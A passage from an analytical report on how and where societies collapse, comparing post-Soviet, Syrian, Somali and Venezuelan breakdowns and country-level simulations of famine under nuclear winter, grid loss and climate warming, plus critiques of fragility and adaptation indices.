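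Popov, in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, treats the fall and the recovery as separate problems. He attributes the fall mainly to the sudden change in relative prices, which would have hurt an industry built on cheap energy however skilled its government was. This fits the similar losses in Estonia and Belarus. Policy could still have determined how long the decline lasted. Ukraine was not at war in 1993, but its inflation passed 10,000% that year, which Dabrowski blames on slow reform and cheap loans to farms and indebted firms.

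Belarus later did almost as well as some of the reformers, according to its own figures. Russia sold it oil and gas at a discount, and Belarus refined the oil and sold the products at world prices. This trade supported the economy in place of reform. However, Jamestown Foundation's *Bouncing off the Bottom* reports that most observers thought the country's growth figures were falsified. Dabrowski has similar doubts about Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, where continued central control may have led officials to overreport output.

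Uzbekistan's fall was probably among the mildest, even if the 18% figure is too low. In an analysis that Dabrowski cites, the economist Jeromin Zettelmeyer explains this by the country's low level of industry, its exportable cotton and its self-sufficiency in energy. *Constructing market-based economies in central Asia* adds that Tashkent had been the administrative capital of Soviet Central Asia, so the new state inherited experienced officials as well as aircraft and military equipment. A low level of industry can't be a sufficient explanation, because Georgia had the deepest fall of all even though only about a tenth of its workers had industrial jobs in 1991, the smallest share in any republic.

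Djankov and Jolevski looked for deeper institutional causes across 29 formerly communist countries. They found that income grew more slowly in countries with an Orthodox Christian majority and in those with less democratic accountability. But the correlation between income growth and a standard democracy score was only 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in growth. In the same data, income per head more than doubled in authoritarian Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan.

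By the mid-1990s the Baltic states had a realistic prospect of joining the European Union, which the other twelve republics lacked. This gave Baltic politicians a reason to continue with painful reforms. Good institutions may have helped the Baltic states qualify for membership, but the offer also helped them build those institutions. Distance from western Europe is therefore correlated with both policy and institutions, and fifteen cases are too few to separate their effects.

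### Falling output and rising deaths

Deaths are harder to misreport than factory output, and they rose sharply. Russian men lost six years of life expectancy between 1990 and 1994, according to *The HIM (Health for Izhevsk Men) trial protocol*. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* puts the low point at 57.4 years, the worst ever recorded there. But 1990 was an unusually good year, because Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol in the late 1980s had temporarily lengthened men's lives. The loss from 1984, before the campaign, was 4.3 years.

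The countries with the deepest falls in output did not always have the worst rise in deaths. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that between 1990 and 1994 the premature death rate among men rose from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000 in Russia, and from 1,090 to 1,773 in Latvia. Latvia's rate was almost as high as Russia's, even though Latvia had no war, reformed quickly and later joined the European Union.

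Life expectancy fell less in Kyrgyzstan than in Russia, even though Kyrgyzstan was much poorer and its output fell further, by 50% compared with 40%. *Divergent Paths for Adult Mortality in Russia and Central Asia* reports that life expectancy for both sexes fell by 3.3 years in Kyrgyzstan between 1990 and 1995, and by 4.6 years in Russia. Drinking probably explains at least part of the difference, since research on Russia links it to many of the deaths among working-age men. If so, drinking, which economic indicators don't measure, made Russia's population more sensitive to the same shock.

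Nobody can rank Georgia and Tajikistan reliably in this way, because many deaths went unrecorded during their wars. *Active Ageing in CIS Countries* notes that health worsened in every member of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics that excludes the Baltic states, but that researchers have mostly studied Russia. The best mortality data therefore come from countries whose states kept working.

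### Drought and civil war in Syria

Between 2006 and 2010, the Fertile Crescent, an arc of farmland from the eastern Mediterranean to Iraq, had its worst drought since measurements began. Crops failed in northeastern Syria, and many farming families moved to the cities. Protests against the government began in March 2011 and turned into a civil war. Over the next 13 years, more than half of Syria's 22 million people fled their homes, and water and sanitation systems broke down, according to *Climate change, armed conflict, forced displacement, and epidemic-prone diseases*. Jordan and Turkey were also short of water but had no comparable breakdown. Iraq was already violent before the drought, and the fighting there eased during the drought years.

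In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, the best-known study of the drought, Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) compared a century of rainfall, temperature and air pressure records with climate models. They found a long-term drying trend that natural variation alone was unlikely to produce, and concluded that human influence on the climate had made a three-year drought this severe two to three times more likely. They also argued that the drought had a "catalytic effect" on the unrest in a country with poor government and unsustainable farming.

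These are two separate claims, and the first gives little support to the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 4% risk of civil war in a normal decade and a 6% risk in a decade with severe drought. If warming doubles the chance of such a drought from 10% to 20%, the overall risk of war rises only from 4.2% to 4.4%. The increase could be much larger, but only if drought strongly affects the risk of war, which the climate models can't test.

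In 2017 the political scientist Jan Selby and colleagues challenged both claims in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*. They found no reliable evidence that warming had caused the drought in Syria itself, as opposed to the wider region. They argued that the drought had led far fewer people to migrate than the 1.5 million often mentioned. Many had other reasons to leave, since in 2008 the government had sharply cut subsidies for the diesel farmers needed to pump water. They also found little sign that migrants from the northeast had played much of a part in the early protests.

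Kelley and colleagues replied that they had presented the drought as one contributing factor, never as the cause of the war. This is a fair description of their paper, although many journalists and politicians had made the stronger claim. But the weaker claim is very hard to refute, because almost any hardship before a war could have contributed to it. Selby and colleagues are more convincing when they ask for evidence of each step from failed crops to armed revolt. *Bridging Research and Policy on Climate Change and Conflict* (2018) summarizes a similar view from the political scientist Joshua Busby. He wants researchers to study intermediate steps, such as food prices and migration, and considers the existing evidence too limited to guide specific policies.

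Comparison with Syria's neighbors shows that the drought was not enough to cause a civil war, but not that it was irrelevant. Syria differed from Jordan much more clearly in its government's violent response to the protests than in rainfall. A government that had kept its subsidies and negotiated with protesters might have survived the same drought.

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria followed the pattern of slow decline and sudden fall. It lost much of the country within a few years, won a large part of it back with Russian and Iranian help, and still held Damascus after 13 years of war. Rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024, and Assad fled on 8 December. Two weeks before it fell, the government would have seemed fairly secure to anyone judging its strength by the territory it held.

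### Somalia and Somaliland

Somalia's president, Siad Barre, fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991, and no central government replaced his. In the south, militias fought over the capital and plundered the farming districts between the two main rivers. A famine in 1991 and 1992 killed more than 200,000 people by common estimates. Later governments depended on foreign troops and controlled little territory, and another famine killed about 260,000 people between 2010 and 2012.

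The northwest, a former British colony that had joined the rest of Somalia in 1960, declared independence as Somaliland in May 1991. It was in no better shape than the rest of the country at the time. Barre's forces had bombed its largest city, Hargeisa, to rubble in 1988, and rival groups in Somaliland fought one another in 1992 and again from 1994. But clan elders organized a series of peace conferences. At the most important one, in Borama in 1993, delegates bargained for months until they agreed on a government with an upper house of elders. Militiamen joined a national army or police force. In 2003 a candidate lost a presidential election by fewer than 300 votes and accepted the result, and in 2024 an opposition leader won and took office peacefully.

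One explanation is the lack of foreign aid. The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argues that because other countries did not recognize Somaliland, its government could not get much aid and had to bargain with the merchants who used the port of Berbera. The merchants paid taxes in return for peace and a say in how the government ran. In the south, armed groups had a reason to fight over Mogadishu, because whoever controlled it could expect access to foreign aid.

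Other differences could explain the result. British officials had left the elders with more authority than the Italians did in the south, and one clan family and one rebel movement dominated the northwest, which made agreement easier. Somaliland is also less unified than its reputation suggests. In 2023 it lost the eastern town of Las Anod to local forces who wanted to be part of Somalia. Somaliland is still good evidence that a single country can contain both a lasting failure and a recovery, so a national average for Somalia in the 1990s would not have described either one.

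A government's collapse also doesn't always make people poorer. The economist Peter Leeson compared Somalia's last years under Barre with the years 2000 to 2005 and found that 14 of 18 development indicators had improved. Trade in livestock grew, private companies set up cheap telephone networks, and emigrants sent money home. Barre's government had been so brutal and corrupt that losing it did less harm than one might expect. Still, comparing the 1980s with the early 2000s leaves out the hundreds of thousands who died in the famine between them.

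### Venezuela's long decline

The Venezuelan state has lost many of its functions but survived. After years of price controls, nationalizations and neglect of the state oil company, the economy began to shrink in 2014, when oil prices fell. By 2020 output had fallen by roughly three-quarters, about as much as Georgia's had in five years. The central bank reported that prices rose by about 130,000% in 2018. US sanctions later worsened the decline, although most of the early damage came before them.

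The Venezuelan state lost its functions one at a time. Hospitals ran out of medicines, criminal groups took over mining districts in the south, and in March 2019 a power failure left most of the country without electricity for days. The government protected Caracas, where the presidency and the army command are, at the expense of other regions. Maracaibo, the second-largest city, had daily power cuts while the capital mostly had electricity. Nearly 8 million people, about a quarter of the population, left the country.

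Venezuela's government adapted, mainly in ways that kept it in power. From 2019 it tolerated the use of US dollars and stopped enforcing many price controls, which restocked the shops for people who had dollars. The economy began to grow slowly from a very low base, but public services did not recover to the same extent. In January 2026 US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York. The state survived his removal, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over at the head of largely the same administration.

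Whether Venezuela collapsed depends on how collapse is defined. For years the state failed to provide necessities to much of its population, and it lost control of some territory. It kept enough soldiers and police to suppress every internal challenge, but this did little to help families without water or medicine in cities such as Maracaibo. If collapse requires the loss of security, law and basic supplies together, Venezuela did not collapse.

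### Help from outside

Each of these countries broke down while the rest of the world kept working. Neighbors took in millions of Syrians and Venezuelans, aid agencies shipped food to Somalia, and the International Monetary Fund lent money to several of the former Soviet republics. Tajikistan, Moldova and others came to rely heavily on the earnings of citizens who worked abroad, many of them in Russia. In a wider collapse, refugees and migrants would have fewer places to go.

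In the invented granary example, the society that could make up 8% a year lasted fifteen years. If half of that 8% came from foreign aid and money from relatives abroad, and both stopped, the same society would last five years under the buffer formula, even if nothing changed inside its borders. Modern cases may therefore make slow failure look more common than it would be if many countries were in trouble at once.

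Outsiders also did a lot of harm. Russia supported separatists in Georgia, foreign powers armed nearly every side in Syria, and Ethiopian troops invaded southern Somalia in 2006. Governments struggling to feed their own people might lack the money or interest to intervene in these ways, so it is uncertain how much these cases understate the danger. Still, outside help with food, work and refuge probably mattered to more people than an end to foreign intervention would have.

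The financial crisis of 2008–2009 gives a small indication of what happens when the countries that help others are in trouble too. Russia's economy shrank by 7.8% in 2009, and the money that migrants sent home fell sharply across the region. Tajikistan's growth halved to 3.9%, while output fell by 6% in Moldova and 14% in Armenia. All three countries could still borrow from international lenders.

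## Simulations of future catastrophes, country by country

No modern society has lived through a shock that crippled nearly every country at once, so researchers have to simulate one. Most of these simulations estimate food supplies, partly because hunger is easier to calculate than the loss of public order.

### From a hazard to a food shortage

These models work as a chain. A climate model, or an assumption about missing supplies, sets the conditions on farms. A crop model turns those conditions into harvests, and a final calculation turns the harvests into calories per person. For a country without trade, that last step is roughly

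F = P × (1 − d) × u,

where F is the food energy an average person gets in a day, P is the energy in the country's normal harvest per person, and d is the fraction of the harvest that the catastrophe destroys. The last factor, u, is the share that people eat themselves instead of feeding it to animals, using it in industry or throwing it away.

If an invented country with a P of 5,000 kilocalories and a u of 50% lost 40% of its harvest, its people would get 1,500 kilocalories a day, too little to live on for long. If they slaughtered most of their animals and ate the feed, u might rise to 80%, which would give them 2,400. Here d combines exposure and sensitivity, and the ability to raise u is a form of adaptive capacity. A country with a very large P can lose much of its harvest before anyone has to go hungry.

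### Nuclear winter

City fires in a nuclear war could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in each country for six amounts of soot. They used output from a climate model to simulate ocean fisheries and four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), and assumed that harvests of other crops would fall by the same proportion. They also assumed that all international food trade would stop and that people would eat all stored food in the first year.

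The table gives four of the six scenarios. In all of them, people eat half of the grain that normally goes to livestock, and farmers use the rest to keep some animals alive. The shares are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
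| 27 | India–Pakistan, 250 weapons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 47 | India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | United States and allies–Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

These totals rest on the most favorable possible assumption about how each country distributes its food, though writers often treat them as a worst case. The calculation assumes that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, which Xia's team took as the minimum for survival, and gives everyone else nothing. Under this rule, a country with 1,000 kilocalories per person a day would keep about half its people alive, whereas almost everyone would eventually starve if the food were shared equally. The totals are therefore the lowest that the team found without trade.

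The assumption that trade ends has the opposite effect, and it accounts for most of the food shortage in the smallest war. Even with normal harvests, an end to trade would leave 5.2% of the population, or about 350 million people, without enough food. The smallest war would leave fewer, 255 million, because eating animal feed would more than make up for the lost crops. Most of the people who starve in that war live in countries that can no longer import food. In the war with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would still produce enough for everyone if people ate all the feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across borders. Eating all the food that households waste would make less difference on its own, reducing the number without food in the largest war from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

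Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues, who modeled continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation. They concluded that many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths could be prevented. Neither extreme seems likely, and Jehn notes that nobody has studied what would move the world toward one or the other.

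The national results are very uneven. These are the changes in food per person in the second year, compared with 2010 and under the same assumptions about livestock:

| Country | 5 million tonnes | 27 million tonnes | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +25% | −81% | −89% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −60% | −82% | −100% |
| United States | +71% | −33% | −79% | −99% |
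| United Kingdom | +31% | −27% | −72% | −94% |
| France | +59% | +28% | +11% | −99% |
| India | −1% | +3% | −18% | −65% |

High northern latitudes lose the most because crops there already get barely enough warmth and would not ripen in time. France gains in three of the four wars because it keeps the grain it would have exported and its people also eat animal feed. The study includes only the effects of soot, so India's small losses exclude direct damage from the bombs, even though India is at war in the first three scenarios.

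These six countries differ most in the middle of the range. Their results span 109 percentage points with 27 million tonnes of soot, but only 35 points with 150 million tonnes, when five of the six have almost no food. A moderate nuclear winter would therefore cause very uneven failures, whereas a severe one would come close to a simultaneous global collapse.

It would also be fast. Jehn cites an estimate that world food stocks amount to about three-quarters of a year's consumption. By the buffer formula, stocks of that size would last about 11 months if food production fell by 80%, and nearly 11 years if it fell by 7%, longer than most of the cooling would last. These are averages, and a country with little or no stored food would run out much sooner. Still, this is one of the few kinds of evidence that support the idea of collapse within months.

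The forecast for each country depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided on this. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from levels that make nuclear winter impossible to levels that guarantee it. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, calculated much milder effects than Xia's colleagues did, but outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check the results. One estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 30 million tonnes of soot, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 million. France would have plenty of food at 30 million tonnes and almost none at 150 million, so even a rough forecast for France requires resolving this dispute.

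The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not settle the question. The committee ran no simulations of its own, but it concluded that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's largest scenario.

Newer studies have refined parts of the chain but have not re-estimated the famine deaths. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025) simulated maize and found that world production would fall by 7% in the smallest war and 80% in the largest, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. They also included ultraviolet light, which would increase as the war damaged the ozone layer. Mulhollem, in *Simulating the unthinkable*, reports that this could increase the worst loss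 to 87%, and that faster-growing varieties could raise production by 10% if farmers could get the seed. The ultraviolet damage would peak six to eight years after the war, so a region that had survived the coldest years could still face further crop losses.

The direct harm to people from ultraviolet radiation would be small compared with the harm from food shortages. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 additional skin cancer deaths over a century, against 255 million people without food in the second year.

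### Five islands that could feed themselves

Some islands would do much better because the ocean cools more slowly than land. Boyd and Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. They reduced each country's normal food production per person by the percentage in an earlier version of Xia's study, then excluded every island that fell below 2,200 kilocalories a day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. With 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 islands passed.

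| Island nation | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | After 150 million tonnes of soot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 27% |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 58% |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 70% |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 4% |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 13% |

These figures come from the first version of the study. The published version revised some of them but named the same five countries.

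Iceland and Vanuatu end up with similar amounts of food because Vanuatu loses almost none of its harvest, while Iceland loses 70% of a harvest more than five times as large as it needs. Iceland could lose somewhat more than predicted and still have enough food, but Vanuatu's supply depends on the model being right about the weather in one part of the Pacific.

Which countries fail also depends on the cutoff. Mauritius fails with 1,948 kilocalories per person, but it would pass at 1,911, which Xia's team used as the minimum for survival. Indonesia would miss that lower cutoff by only 3%, but classing it as a failure makes it look as badly off as the Philippines, which would have 979 kilocalories per person.

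The five nations together have about 32 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population. If these were the only countries that kept functioning, collapse would technically be uneven, but it would still reach the countries where the other 99.6% of people live.

They would also need more than food. New Zealand came second to Australia in Boyd and Wilson's wider comparison of 13 indicators, such as infrastructure, political stability and health security. King and Jones also shortlisted it, using a different method. But New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its refined fuel. Its exported dairy products could supply 142% of the population's food energy needs even in a severe nuclear winter, provided farmers and dairies could still run tractors, milk tankers and refrigerators.

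An average over 13 indicators can hide a weakness like this, because a good score for education raises the average but doesn't help deliver fuel. Boyd and Wilson warn that as fuel ran short and irreplaceable parts failed, New Zealand could slide to something like eighteenth-century farming. They acknowledge that some earlier work on island refuges, including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade. New Zealand might therefore survive a fast collapse and then go through a slow one, which would make it a poor example of a region that adapts over decades.

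### Farming without electricity or industry

A country could also lose fuel and fertilizer without a change in climate. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) simulated a worldwide loss of electricity. A solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, coordinated cyberattacks or a pandemic so deadly that workers stayed home could cause such a loss. Large transformers are often custom-made and take one to two years to replace, so a widespread failure could last a long time.

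The researchers compared harvests around the world in small map squares with the nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers used there, while accounting for climate and soil. Their equation has the form

ln(yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where each x is an input or a local condition and each b measures its effect. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, removing an input multiplies the yield by a fixed factor. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen use to none cuts the predicted yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. A field that loses both keeps 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third, of its yield. A field that never received either loses nothing. This is why the most industrialized farming has the most to lose.

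In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their machines and about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertilizer, but electric irrigation pumps stop. From the second year on, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are gone. Average yields then fall by 35% for rice, 42% for soybeans and 48% for wheat and maize.

| Continent | Yield loss in year 1 | Yield loss from year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |
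| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Europe and South America | About 25% | 44% |
| North America and Oceania | About 30% | 48% |

For Africa and Asia, the table shows the average over both periods because Moersdorf and colleagues found little difference between the periods. Europe does about as well as Africa in the first year but far worse a year later. European farms depend on stocks as a buffer, so ranking the continents after twelve months would give the wrong order.

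The African figure is probably the least reliable, because the equation predicts low yields poorly and low yields are common in Africa. The equation also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, perhaps because farmers spray most where pests are worst. Any comparison of places as they are today can mislead in the same way, since farms with more fertilizer often have better roads, seeds and advice too. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include improved crop varieties, which they think made their estimates of the losses too low.

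More people can also go hungry where the loss is smaller. Suppose one country grows twice the food it needs and loses 48%, while another grows 80% of what it needs and loses 26%. The first then grows 104% of what it needs and the second 59%. Many African countries import grain, so Africa could have the worst famine even with the smallest loss of yield.

A nuclear war would probably combine this hazard with the cold. In a severe nuclear winter, New Zealand would have 4,000 kilocalories of food left per person. Applying the 48% loss for Oceania reduces that to 2,080, just below Boyd and Wilson's threshold, while Australia would still have more than 4,900. This estimate is rough, because the 48% refers to four crops and much of New Zealand's food comes from cows on pasture. The two losses could also overlap, since a field too cold to ripen wheat would have no wheat harvest left to lose. But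 New Zealand's place among the five looks much less secure than Australia's.

### A hotter climate and less money to adapt

Climate change warms the planet, whereas nuclear winter would cool it, and it acts far more slowly. Timothy Lenton and colleagues estimated in 2023 how many people it would leave outside the "human climate niche", the range of average temperatures in which most people have historically lived. Population density peaks where the yearly average is about 13°C, with a smaller peak near 27°C, mainly in South Asia. About 9% of the world's people, more than 600 million, were already outside the niche. If the world warmed by 2.7°C, roughly the warming expected under government policies at the time, the share would reach about a third by the end of the century, with a range of 22 to 39%.

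The most severe exposure is to average yearly temperatures of 29°C or more, which few places have today. With 2.7°C of warming, about 2 billion people would live in such heat, including more than 600 million in India and more than 300 million in Nigeria. Almost all of Burkina Faso and Mali would be that hot. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would reduce the total about fivefold, with 90 million people exposed in India and fewer than 40 million in Nigeria.

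Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, infer from the niche that warming may easily overwhelm societies' capacity to adapt. That goes further than the evidence, because the niche shows where people have settled, which also depends on soils, rivers and history. Singapore is rich and stable with an average temperature of about 28°C, but its people can afford air conditioning and imported food, and most people in Mali can't. Lenton's numbers measure exposure, so we can't use them to tell which of the exposed countries would collapse.

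Countries can also be compared by estimates of lost income, but one of the most widely cited proved unreliable. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *Nature* that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, with the largest losses in poorer, hotter regions. They retracted the paper in December 2025. The result depended heavily on faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s, and corrections widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%.

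Cooler and richer countries are exposed indirectly, through the places that supply them. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) warns that the decline of ecosystems abroad threatens British security and prosperity. It identifies six ecosystems that are strategically important to the UK and describes how their decline could disrupt food, water, health and supply chains. According to MarineNews' *Biodiversity loss emerges as national security threat* (2026), some critical ecosystems could face collapse within five years.

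The assessment covers the collapse of ecosystems, which is different from the collapse of societies. Seddon (2026), in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*, explains that it applies "reasonable worst-case" planning, which security officials use for other serious threats, so it is not a forecast of what will most likely happen. The public version may be incomplete. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* says the government published it only after a Freedom of Information request, and cites a report in The Times that the full version warned of mass migration.

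Poor countries have less money to adapt, and help from abroad is likely to shrink. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that developed countries' pledges of public money for climate projects had dropped from a recent level of around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Most earlier pledges expired in 2025, and the United Kingdom was the only major donor to make a new one. COP31, the United Nations climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, ended without a final agreement. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond not having an agreement, the predicted 70% drop in climate finance* (2026) calls the fall in pledges one of the most serious concerns from the meeting.

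This is a fall in promises, and actual payments may differ. Germany, France and Japan could still announce new money. Direct public spending by donor countries also makes up only about a third of the climate finance that reaches developing countries, so if it fell by 71% and everything else stayed the same, the total would fall by about 24%. But Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at the conference that even tripling adaptation funding would cover less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs. If so, current funding already covers less than a ninth. Cuts would reduce adaptive capacity in many of the most exposed places and so widen the gap between regions.

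### How the order changes with the hazard

Comparing the hazards shows how little one ranking reveals about another.

| Hazard | Regions hit hardest | Regions hit least | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized nuclear war (27 million tonnes of soot) | North Korea, Russia, China | France, Pakistan, India | Food per person in nuclear-armed countries, from soot alone |
| Full-scale nuclear war (150 million tonnes) | Most of the Northern Hemisphere's middle and high latitudes | Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu, Solomon Islands | Food per person |
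| Loss of electricity and industry, from year 2 | North America, Oceania | Africa | Yields of four crops |
| Warming of 2.7°C | India, Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Mali | Cold countries such as Canada and Russia | People living in average temperatures of 29°C or more |

A country's prospects depend so much on the hazard that no region is safe from everything. Russia would be one of the last places to become too hot but one of the first to run out of food in a nuclear winter. Oceania has the best prospects in a nuclear winter but ties for the largest loss of crop yields without industry. India does relatively well when the world cools but badly when it warms.

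Australia comes closest to being an exception. It could lose half its harvest and still feed its people several times over, and most of them live in the cooler south. But it imports most of its liquid fuel, and many people would try to reach it in a global famine.

An overall ranking would also have to weigh each hazard by its probability. Warming is already happening, while most estimates of the risk of nuclear war that Boyd and Wilson cite lie between 0.1% and 10% a year. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war over 75 years is about 7%, and at 1% it is 53%. Not every nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. This range is too wide to settle whether a cold country such as Russia or a hot one such as Nigeria faces the greater total danger.

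### Panic, war, migration and governments

All these models calculate food or heat, and none simulates a breakdown of social order. Xia's team assumed that each country would distribute its food in an orderly way, even though that would mean giving nothing to a large part of the population. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that trucks would still bring supplies to farmers and food to consumers. If people hoarded food or looted warehouses, a country with enough calories in the models could still collapse. The National Academies committee lists panic, hoarding and mass displacement among the likely consequences of nuclear war, and considers human behavior one of the hardest parts to predict. It adds that uncertainty accumulates at every step of the chain, so the results for society are less certain than those for the climate.

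Migration could completely change the ranking of countries. In Boyd and Wilson's figures for the largest war, Australia could feed 85 million additional people, while neighboring Indonesia would be unable to feed 44 million of its people and the Philippines nearly 61 million. Australia could export enough food to cover Indonesia's shortage, but not both countries' shortages. If it exported nothing, some of those people would probably come by boat, and Australia's government would have to choose between admitting them and using force. The surplus estimate assumes that nobody migrates to Australia or attacks it.

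Governments could also do much better than the models assume. With 16 million tonnes of soot, food per person in the United States falls by 46% if farmers go on feeding animals as usual, but by less than 1% if people eat half of the feed grain. In India, the same change makes a difference of less than five percentage points. A government could decide to redirect feed grain within weeks, and this would matter more to Americans than most differences in climate between countries, but only if officials could enforce the decision while people were afraid of running out of food.

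## Rankings of countries by fragility and resilience

Whether officials could enforce rationing on a frightened population depends on how well the government works, which the food models don't measure. Several organizations try to measure it by ranking countries on fragility, resilience or preparedness. Rankings that predicted which countries cope badly would be the most practical evidence on which regions would fail first. Researchers have tested some of these rankings against real events, with mixed results.

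### How a score is built

The best-known ranking is probably the Fragile States Index, which the Fund for Peace, an American research organization, has published since 2005. Its analysts score each country from 0 to 10 on 12 indicators, such as public services, refugees and divisions among elites. The scores are added together, and the worst possible total is 120.

Such a total can hide a fatal weakness, as the average in Boyd and Wilson's comparison of islands did. A country that scores 5 on all twelve indicators totals 60, and so does one that scores 10 on six and 0 on the other six, although the second may have no working police force. The index is also better at describing breakdowns than at predicting them. Somalia and Yemen usually rank among the most fragile countries, but both have had years of war. The 2010 edition put Tunisia and Libya in the more stable half of 177 countries, but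 Tunisia's president fled an uprising in January 2011, and Libya was in a civil war within weeks.

The Notre Dame Global Adaptation Index, or ND-GAIN, covers only climate change and uses a more elaborate formula. Chen, Noble and colleagues (2024), in *University of Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative Country Index Technical Report*, explain how they combine 45 indicators. They first convert each one to a scale from 0 to 1. If child malnutrition ranged from 0 to 40% across the world, for example, a country with 10% would score 0.25. They then average 36 indicators into a vulnerability score V and nine into a readiness score R, which measures how well a country could use money for adaptation. The final score is

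(R − V + 1) × 50.

A country with a readiness of 0.7 and a vulnerability of 0.3 therefore scores 70 out of 100. The formula gives equal weight to six parts, but the parts contain very different numbers of indicators:

| Part of the score | Indicators | Examples | Most that one indicator can change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | Projected changes in cereal yields and floods | 1.4 points |
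| Sensitivity | 12 | Dependence on imported food and energy | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive capacity | 12 | Medical staff, dams, paved roads | 1.4 points |
| Economic readiness | 1 | The World Bank's Doing Business score | 16.7 points |
| Governance readiness | 4 | Rule of law, control of corruption | 4.2 points |
| Social readiness | 4 | Education, inequality | 4.2 points |

Ease of doing business thus counts as much as all 12 measures of exposure combined, and 12 times as much as dependence on imported food. This weighting makes some sense for an index meant partly to guide investors, but much less for predicting collapse. The World Bank stopped publishing its Doing Business report in 2021 because of irregularities in the data, but Chen and colleagues still list it. When recent years are missing, they generally reuse the last reported value.

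The exposure scores are projections for the coming decades and stay the same from year to year, according to ND-GAIN's *Methodology*. A country's score can therefore change only through its sensitivity, adaptive capacity and readiness. Chen and colleagues left out income per person to avoid penalizing poor countries twice, but ND-GAIN acknowledges that its scores are still highly correlated with income, so the ranking largely follows wealth.

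### King and Jones's shortlist

King and Jones's *Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’* uses ND-GAIN to identify countries that might keep a good part of their institutions and technology if the global economy broke down. King and Jones scored the top 20 countries in ND-GAIN from 1 to 5 on farmland per person, isolation from large populations that might migrate there, and domestic energy and manufacturing. Only countries with more than 10 of the 15 possible points made the shortlist. King and Jones then divided each total by the country's ND-GAIN rank to get a final rating.

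| Country | ND-GAIN rank | Farmland per person (km²) | Farmland points | Isolation points | Energy and manufacturing points | Total | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 0.002 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Excluded |
| New Zealand | 2 | 0.023 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Sweden | 5 | 0.003 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Excluded |
| Iceland | 9 | 0.053 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 0.003 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 1.0 |
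| Australia | 13 | 0.158 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Canada | 18 | 0.016 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Excluded |
| United States | 19 | 0.012 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Excluded |
| Ireland | 20 | 0.009 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 0.6 |

Norway ranks first in ND-GAIN, but only about 2.7% of its land is farmland. (The paper's appendix gives 0.27%, which must be a slip because it would yield a tenth of the stated area per person.) King and Jones cite estimates that feeding one person on a vegetarian diet takes between 0.0001 and 0.002 km². Norway has roughly enough farmland per person to meet the highest estimate, and New Zealand has more than ten times as much per person as Norway.

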